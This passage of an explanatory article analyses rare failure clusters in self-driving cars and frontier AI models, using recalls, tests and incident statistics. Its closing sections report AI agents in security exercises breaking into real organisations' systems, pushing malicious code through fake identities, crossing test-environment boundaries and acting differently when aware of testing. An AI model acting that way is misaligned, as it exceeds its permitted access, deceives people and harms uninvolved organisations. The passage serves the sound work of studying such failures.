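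Their basic simulation used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, where the test car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of normal traffic. To estimate a crash rate p to within 30%, with 90% confidence, random testing needs

n ≈ (1.645 ÷ 0.3)² ÷ p ≈ 190 million drives

With the trained traffic, the test car crashed about 20,000 times as often, and reaching the same precision took an average of 91,000 drives, about 2,100 times fewer than without it. For 25-kilometre drives on a three-lane highway, the speed-up was about 940 times.

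The largest gains came from tests with a real car on two tracks in Michigan. The car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, responded to simulated traffic around it. Feng and colleagues reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that ordinary testing would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, respectively. The paper's claimed speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times covers both the simulations and the track tests.

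This speed-up applies to estimating the crash rate in the modelled traffic, and testers would not necessarily find every failure cluster 1,000 times sooner. The comparison also counts only evaluation runs and leaves out the work of training the traffic. Feng and colleagues modelled mainly moving vehicles and the shape of the road, and suggest adding features such as weather later.

### A test on commercial truck software

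Most of this research used simple or open-source driving software, which fails more easily than a commercial product. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tried two search methods on driving software from Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

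| Method | Runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | None | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% of runs | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based search | 300 | 3.1% of runs | $0.52 |

The percentages measure how well each search found collisions, not how often the truck would crash on the road. By the rule of three, 2,000 random runs without a collision show only that the collision rate in this scenario is probably below 0.15%, which is consistent with the searches finding collisions.

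Diffusion-based search repeatedly keeps the runs that came closest to a collision and trains a generative model to produce more like them. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but they were more varied and far more probable under the assumed sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same type of collision repeatedly, so a developer could easily mistake its many collisions for many separate weaknesses.

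Warner and colleagues grouped failures much as slice discovery does. They reduced the error patterns from 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing to their main components and found three groups. Replaying a typical pattern from these groups reproduced the failures in the same scenario and in similar ones, so engineers can work on a few repeatable cases instead of 300 recordings.

The results depend on the assumed sensor errors. Warner and colleagues used an error limit that a sensor should meet, not measurements from a real truck, so the most likely collisions in the simulation may not be the most likely on the road. The search could also shift the other vehicle's sensed position but could not make the vehicle go undetected, so it could not have reproduced the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford's system did not register a stopped car until the last half-second.

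### What the algorithms cannot find

Slice discovery can't find a failure that is missing from the data. If a situation appears in one image in 10,000, a collection the size of Apple's would contain about one example. GH-ESD normally needs at least five examples to look for a trend, which would take about 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues accept that statistics alone may not reveal underrepresented failures, and expect people will have to work more closely with the algorithms.

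The data must also label failures as errors. Waymo's logs would have contained every illegal pass of a school bus, but the driving software had selected passing as the correct action, so an algorithm searching those logs would need a separate check to mark each pass as an error.

Simulator search can create situations that nobody has recorded, but only from what the simulator's designers included. A group of errors found in road data can show engineers what to add to the simulator. Neither kind of search is much help with a situation that is missing from both the road data and the simulator.

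None of these studies documents an algorithm finding a real cluster of safety failures before incidents revealed it. The closest case is Lee and colleagues' work on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions, but the near-collisions they found were simulated. While the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system, they searched prototypes for the most likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported the results to its developers.

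Proving that an algorithm prevented failures is hard, because a fault that engineers fix before release causes no incidents. Companies may also have found clusters this way without publishing them. More convincing evidence would be a dated description of a cluster that an algorithm found before release, followed by failures of that kind in vehicles that had not yet been repaired.

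## What happens after a cluster is found

Once a company knows about a failure cluster, it can change the software, change what its supervisors do, or keep the system out of the situation. Each response lowers a different term in this product:

harmful failures per week = encounters per week × conditional failure rate × share of failures that no supervisor corrects

In the earlier example of a fleet that fails six times a week in one kind of scene, a supervisor who corrected nine out of ten failures would leave an average of 0.6 uncorrected failures a week. Halving any one of the three terms halves the harm, but the responses differ in cost, speed and how easy it is to check that they worked.

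| Response | Term it lowers | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the software | Conditional failure rate | Waymo's school-bus hotfix | Showing that it worked can take months |
| Change supervision | Share left uncorrected | Tesla's Autopilot recall | Attention is hard to measure |
| Restrict the system | Encounters | Waymo's freeway pause | Lost service and lost evidence |

### How long a repaired system must stay quiet

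After a repair, a few weeks without failures may be luck. Suppose that failures used to arrive independently at an average rate r. Divide a period t into n short intervals, each with a chance rt/n of containing a failure. The chance that none of them does is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, and as the intervals get shorter this approaches

chance of no failures by luck = e^(−rt)

Waymo linked 12 citations to its school-bus fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about 1.7 a week. If the hotfix had done nothing, the chance of two weeks without a citation would have been e^(−3.4), or about 3%, so two such weeks would be good evidence that the hotfix had some effect.

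They would be poor evidence that it had solved the problem, because a partial repair also makes quiet weeks more likely:

| Share of the old failure rate that remains | Chance of two quiet weeks | Quiet weeks needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 18% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 43% | 7 |
| 10% | 71% | 18 |

The last column is 3 divided by the remaining weekly rate, which is the rule of three again. Showing that a repair removed more than 90% of the failures takes ten times as long as showing that it removed any.

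The rate before the repair is also uncertain, since twelve citations in seven weeks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 3 a week. Companies also tend to make repairs after a bad spell, which may be partly chance, so the rate just before a repair is often higher than the long-run rate. Either problem can make a useless repair look effective.

The formula also assumes that exposure stays the same. Waymo finished its hotfix on 17 November 2025, ten days before Thanksgiving. If schools close for one of the two weeks, the chance of seeing no citations by luck rises from 3% to 18%.

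Counting encounters instead of weeks avoids this problem. If the old software failed in 1% of its encounters with stopped school buses, then by the rule of three Waymo needs about 300 encounters without a failure to show that the new software does better, whether those take two weeks of term or six months that include a long holiday. Waymo could count encounters from its own logs, but not from the cameras on the buses.

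Engineers can learn that a repair was incomplete sooner than they can confirm that it worked, because one more failure with the same cause is enough to show that it was incomplete. However, someone has to establish that the cause was the same.

### Asking more of the supervisor

In its December 2023 recall (23V838), Tesla used stronger alerts and the threat of losing automatic steering to keep drivers attentive, rather than improving Autopilot's response to stopped vehicles.

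Small changes in supervision can have large effects. Raising the share of failures that drivers correct from 99% to 99.5% halves the number of crashes, and a drop to 98% doubles it. A better warning could therefore prevent as many crashes as a large improvement in the software. But if drivers pay less attention because the system has become more reliable, that could cancel out much of the improvement.

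In the emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, the drivers already had their hands on the wheel, so a more prominent reminder to hold it would have done little to help them. Suspending automatic steering is similarly limited because it affects only drivers whose lapses the car detects.

Crash counts are poor evidence for resolving RQ24009, the recall query that NHTSA opened in April 2024 into Tesla's remedy. The 2025 change in reporting rules could lower the counts without any change in safety. Updates to the driving software can also change how often drivers need to intervene, so the new alerts might not be the cause of a fall in crashes.

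Investigators could get an answer sooner by comparing how long drivers look away, and how quickly they respond to Autopilot's mistakes, before and after the update. They would need to repeat the measurements some months later, in case drivers got used to the alerts.

### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

By mid-2026, NHTSA was receiving evidence that driverless cars, which have no one at the wheel to take over, also had trouble at emergency scenes. On 8 July, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

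Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but has an inadequate design. He added that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", so developers could not dismiss the failures as freak events.

The claim is right for emergency vehicles in general, which Waymo's cars encounter often enough for a useful test within about 30,000 miles. It is less convincing for particular scenes, such as an officer directing traffic who disappears behind a lorry. The letter gives no counts or mileage, so it does not show which scenes caused most of the problems or which companies' cars performed worst.

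Morrison asked developers to start fixing the problem immediately and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. He warned of enforcement against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. In the letter, he did not order a recall or set a deadline for repairs.

In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, NHTSA reported that it had begun longer-term work, developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major guidance for their developers since 2017. US law requires vehicle standards to be objective, which favours fixed, repeatable tests, and these have the same gaps as any scenario catalogue.

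One failure of this general kind led to a recall in November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo taxi followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The defect was that a car might stop for a hand signal but not stay stopped.

The recall covered 4,488 cars running software older than a 17 September update, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), which cites NHTSA's notice. Waymo had finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

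The taxis that passed school buses had also stopped correctly and then moved too soon. One possible safeguard is for the car to stay stopped until it detects clear permission to go, even if it loses sight of the person who told it to stop. But a taxi could then remain stuck after the officer has left, and it could block an ambulance.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows that a cluster of failures can return after a repair. It led to two recalls in 2026, and news reports sometimes confuse their dates and figures.

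| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which taxis drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs a software repair, and starts returning taxis to freeways on 25 June |
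| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 6 November | Waymo makes an update to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more taxis enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo pauses freeway service nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files recalls over closed lanes and hand signals |

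The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's own chronology. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation system and able to use freeways without a driver. Waymo attributed the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

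Waymo promised only general software improvements and new operational protocols when it filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June. The amended report of 2 July describes a repair that combined all three responses. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority and slowed the car when the car might be in one. Operational changes helped taxis avoid closures planned by road authorities. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for taxis that still entered a construction zone.

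Slowing down makes remote help more useful. A taxi travelling at 65 mph covers about 950 feet in the ten seconds a remote worker might take to understand the scene and answer. At 15 mph, it covers 220 feet.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn events using the filing for the later recall, 26E086. The filing lists eight events up to 6 November and three on 9 November, and covers 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that some coverage gives 3,871 cars for the November recalls, but that is the June figure.

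On 5 November, three taxis "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as reported in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). If both dates are right, this event is one of the earlier eight and is separate from the one on 9 November. According to the recall filing, as quoted in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), the last three entries came after Waymo's update of 6 November. Within three days of its release, therefore, the update had failed to keep taxis out of closed lanes.

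Closed lanes also complicate the statistics of judging a repair. The formula e^(−rt) assumes that failures arrive independently, but one confusing closure can catch several taxis running the same software on the same night. The 13 spring entries fell on only three dates:

| Way of counting, 11 April to 18 May | Weekly rate | Chance of two quiet weeks by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 13 separate entries | 2.5 | 0.7% |
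| 3 dates with entries | 0.57 | 32% |

The second row is closer to the truth, because seven taxis driving through the same gap in the cones provide little more information than one. Two weeks without an incident after the June repair would have been very weak evidence that it worked. Both rows also somewhat underestimate the rate for unrestricted service, because Waymo limited freeway driving for part of that period.

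A much longer quiet period could also have misled the company. The November filing lists events only from 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway service began to resume. If no events occurred in those 14 weeks, the June repair would have seemed a clear success, because at the old rate of 0.57 events a week, the chance of such a gap was about 1 in 3,000. Eight events then followed in just over five weeks.

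A later software release might have undone part of the repair, or the taxis might have encountered closures with a different layout. The newer sixth-generation cars, which the June recall did not cover, might also have contributed. A quiet summer is evidence about that summer's software and closures, so the count should restart when either changes substantially.

### Keeping the system out

Restricting where and when a system operates can work before anyone understands the cause of its failures. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers all 3,791 affected cars.

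Waymo described keeping its cars away from likely floods as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. NHTSA did not treat this as completing the recall. In its reply, the agency marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing it.

A narrow restriction preserves more of the service but needs better information. Waymo can avoid roads where it expects flooding, but a blocked drain can flood a road even when the forecast is clear. It can route taxis around planned lane closures, but its maps may not show an emergency closure or a late change to the roadworks. Keeping taxis off every freeway is much more disruptive, but it requires knowing only which roads are freeways.

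California imposed the broad restriction. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" by Waymo's vehicles "into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective measures, and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also cited a taxi that tried to pass highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 on 6 November while they were running a traffic break, in which police cars slow all the lanes behind them.

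The ban took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, so the pause covered all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, dates that decision to Wednesday 18 November, but Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported it on Tuesday evening.

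Keeping robotaxis off freeways makes some trips slower for passengers. Before Waymo's taxis could use freeways, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that the cars took longer than ordinary taxis to cross the city, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

The pause may also make some trips less safe, because taxis encounter more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians on city streets. Suppose the pause moves 500,000 miles of driving a week from freeways to streets, and streets have 0.5 more injury crashes per million miles than freeways. The pause would then cause one extra injury crash every four weeks. Without the pause, at the autumn rate, taxis would have entered closed lanes about six times in that period. The pause would therefore prevent more injury crashes than it caused only if more than about one in six of those entries would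 have led to an injury crash.

None of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision, but 11 entries are only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in four leads to a collision. A collision with road workers at freeway speed is also likely to do far more harm than an average injury crash on a city street, which strengthens the case for the pause even if such collisions are rare.

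Restricting where a system operates also removes the evidence needed to tell when the restriction can safely end. Once taxis stop using freeways, they cannot enter closed freeway lanes, so a month without such an event is no evidence that the new software works. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If those cars drive 5% of the taxis' former freeway miles, and the old rate was 1.6 closed-lane entries a week, they would need about 38 weeks without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the new software was any better.

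Waymo could shorten that time by sending the test cars to closures on purpose. If they met closed lanes 20 times as often per mile as the taxis did, collecting the same evidence would take about two weeks. The company would have to count a failure whenever a specialist stopped the car from entering a closed lane, since the specialist's job is to prevent such entries. It would also need many different closures, because repeated runs past the same cones would not be independent tests, just as seven taxis failing at one site are not seven independent failures.

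Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. The demand for proof is broader than a fix for closed lanes, which makes sense given the traffic break on Interstate 280. A car that always avoided traffic cones could still try to overtake a police car that was slowing traffic.

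## Frontier models in rare, high-stakes situations

California could keep Waymo's taxis off its freeways because maps show where the freeways are. The dangerous situations frontier models encounter have less clear boundaries because they mostly consist of text. Three of them may be failure clusters: long conversations with people in crisis, medical emergencies that people describe to a chatbot, and security exercises in which an AI agent can reach real computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself in many steps.

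### Long conversations with people in crisis

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who mentions suicide. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis line at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows.

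OpenAI wrote that it published sooner than planned because of "recent heartbreaking cases". One lawsuit, over a teenager's suicide, alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. OpenAI reports that a court has since combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Lawsuits can reveal details of conversations that outsiders wouldn't otherwise see. But lawyers and reporters start from conversations that ended badly, so these cases, like NHTSA's first list of Autopilot crashes, don't show how often the system handled the same situation well.

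OpenAI's standard tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental-health emergencies. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It had also acknowledged that an older model, GPT-4o, sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". In October, it added the two missing areas to the standard tests for future releases and built a new test set of difficult long conversations.

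OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common such conversations are and compares the August version of GPT-5 with an updated one. The test scores below are the share of responses that followed OpenAI's guidelines in more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | August score | October score |
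|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the 0.15% who express suicidal thoughts amount to over a million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly, because the software that finds these conversations also flags harmless ones. For example, if 0.05% of messages express suicidal thoughts, a million messages include 500 that do. Software that caught 450 of those and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would flag about 1,450 messages, nearly three times the true number.

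OpenAI tested its models on conversations in which they were likely to fail, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that in ordinary use ChatGPT gives a poor answer to one suicidal person in eleven. OpenAI reported only relative improvements for real traffic. Poor responses there fell by about 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and 80% for emotional reliance, compared with 89%, 61% and 94% on the tests. For two of the three topics, the improvement was larger on the tests than in real traffic.

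Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened, because they have more replies. If each reply had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be 1% in a conversation with ten replies and 26% in one with 300. Length itself is a problem only if the failure rate per reply rises as the conversation goes on. OpenAI's August statement implies that it does, as does its October test of long conversations, in which the updated model's safety "holds up better" than before. OpenAI put the reliability of its latest models in such conversations at over 95%.

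Failures are likely to cluster here because people can recognise the situation in advance and the developer reports that its safeguards are weaker in it. Without an absolute failure rate, it is unclear how much weaker they are in real use. If even 0.1% of the more than one million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week received a harmful answer, that would be more than 1,000 people.

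In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described updates that help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, the updates improved safe responses on a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. If safe responses became 39% more common, at most 72% of responses were safe before the update. Like the earlier figures, these presumably come from hard cases, so neither the old share nor the new one would apply to typical conversations.

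### Medical emergencies

An absolute failure rate is available for medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), but only from a test. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. On 23 February, *Nature Medicine* published a study testing the tool by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, NDTV reported. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

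The researchers used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency for each case, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to TechBriefly (2026). The researchers then gave the tool 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to insurance, and collected 960 responses.

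ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency and badly on the highest and lowest. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it understated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. A tendency to give intermediate advice, such as seeing a doctor in the next day or two, would produce this pattern.

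The tool therefore made more errors in some other cases than in emergencies, but its errors in emergencies could do the most harm. A needless trip to hospital wastes time and money. But the tool advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours, and this complication of diabetes can kill quickly without treatment.

Ramaswamy, quoted in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, said the tool did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions but struggled when the danger was less obvious. If a third of the emergency responses concerned textbook cases and the tool got all of those right, it would have failed on 78% of the rest. The hip-fracture network described earlier was similarly weak on subtle fractures.

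Medical Economics notes that the tool sometimes mentioned the warning signs in its explanation but still advised waiting. Teaching it more medicine might not fix such cases, because the knowledge was already in its answer. Waymo's taxis made a comparable error when they detected a stopped school bus and then drove past it.

*ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study* points out that earlier research had shown ChatGPT could pass medical exams. But a model could pass an exam and still fail on nearly every subtle emergency.

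One weakness of the test is that the 16 versions of each case are not independent. If the 60 cases were spread evenly over the four levels of urgency, only 15 would be emergencies, and failing every version of eight of them would produce a 53% failure rate. The result also depends on the choice of cases, and the failure rate would have been lower with more strokes and fewer cases of ketoacidosis. Real patients may also leave out an important symptom, or mention it only when the chatbot asks.

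Subtle emergencies meet the definition of a cluster within this test, but that description was written after the results were known. Other researchers could check it by writing new cases of ketoacidosis and impending respiratory failure, both of which the tool underestimated, before seeing how it responds. They could also repeat the original 960 prompts on each new model, because the published figures cover only the tool's first weeks and OpenAI has since released newer models.

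Around 40 million US adults use the tool for health advice each day, according to OpenAI figures cited by Digital Health, but it is also unclear how many of them describe an emergency. If one in 10,000 described a subtle emergency, there would be 4,000 such cases a day.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Developers test a model's hacking ability with exercises in which it must retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during such exercises. The instructions stated that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

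On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, which found the three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

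That search missed some runs with internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It changed its view after studying the incidents more closely. In the one that concerned it most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system.

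Researchers also edited the evidence in the original run and restarted Mythos 5 from points within it. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic calls the two underlying problems biased reasoning and recklessness.

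Anthropic's pre-release model tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since added one. In a staged version, it counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. It also gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could finish only by crossing the boundary of their test environment.

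| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to cross the boundary in ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

For comparison, six of the original 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the software that staged the exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap is so large that the situation clearly mattered. Based on the second column, "security exercise" seems too narrow a description, just as "emergency scene" was for Autopilot. The failures seem to happen more broadly when the model cannot complete a task within the rules.

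Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Many of Claude's training settings are simulations, so models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would be a shortcut, like relying on the background in the bird photographs.

Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release probably made things worse. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task. The version without those exercises did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The team had much the same problem as a team that judges an update by its overall failure rate.

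The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour in July. It had deliberately allowed internet access in a security exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI discovered the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems.

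Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten failed runs, out of 43 attempts at the exercise (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in one of 35 runs, and the other five models failed in none of their 44. If every run had been equally likely to fail, Mythos 5 would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of accounting for at least nine of the ten failures. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Like the failures of the seven taxis that drove into the same closed lanes, these ten therefore provide less evidence than ten independent failures would.

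Unsolvable tasks only partly explain this behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, a configuration error led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but other agents took actions that weren't permitted even when they had everything they needed. Mistakenly believing that a situation is simulated doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models.

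Newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Recognition of a test shaped something the model did in 43% of Anthropic's audit records for the later Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Models that recognise a test might behave better than they would in real use. But they might have behaved worse in Anthropic's staged exercise, where they took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated the systems or people involved as fake. The rates in the table could therefore be too high or too low.

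Of the three candidates, this one has the best evidence for a cluster, because two organisations saw the behaviour independently and both reproduced it in staged runs. The main unknown is how often models meet the conditions for it outside testing. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for a cyberattack and additional safeguards are running, but says it doesn't know how often people give its models impossible tasks or unclear permissions.

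### How these cases differ from vehicle crashes

Testers can list the ways an encounter with a parked fire engine varies, such as the engine's angle, the lighting and the speed of the approaching car, but they can't do the same for conversations. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested 16 versions of each case, but a real patient could describe the same symptoms in thousands of ways, in one message or over fifty.

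Failures by frontier models are also harder to identify than driving failures. Nobody disputes that a Tesla hit a fire engine in Culver City, and a school bus's stop arm is either out or not. But clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also has to estimate which conversations involve a crisis, so both the numerator and denominator of its conditional failure rate are uncertain.

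Austin's school district could document Waymo's violations because it had cameras on its buses. Outsiders cannot observe private conversations with a model in the same way, and most users would not want them to. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. The developer keeps records of both the conversations that go well and those that go badly, so it can calculate failure rates that regulators and researchers cannot.

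A car crash happens at the time and place of the failure, but a chatbot's failure can cause harm later and elsewhere. Someone who follows its advice to wait may become critically ill a day later, and the hospital may never learn about the advice. In the Mythos 5 incident that Anthropic studied, software published by the model ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that had no connection with the exercise.

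NHTSA collects crash reports from many manufacturers under one set of rules, but the organisations involved in the 2026 security incidents mostly searched their own records and used their own definitions. AISI counted 19 actions in ten runs, while Anthropic counted four incidents in seven runs. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that it had no evidence of similar cases after an initial scan of its own evaluations. These counts can't simply be added together or turned into an industry-wide rate.

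Language models have an advantage for investigators because an agent's record covers every step it took, and researchers can restart the model from any of them. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash stored only two seconds of data. Restarting a model can overturn a reassuring result. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, and in July the company cited this as a hopeful sign. When researchers later restarted the model repeatedly from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

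## Estimating rare failures of frontier models

People send language models billions of queries a day, far more than any developer can test before release. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 query in 10 million. The chance that a test of 100,000 queries finds no such answer is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 99%

The same model would give about 100 dangerous answers in a billion queries. But by the rule of three, the clean test is also compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries.

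Some researchers try to close this gap by extrapolating from small tests. Others build tests from real conversations or search records of what models have already done.

### Extreme-value forecasting

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. Their method has four steps:

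1. For each test query, estimate p, the probability that it produces the bad output. One way is to sample many answers and count the bad ones.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope, a, is negative.
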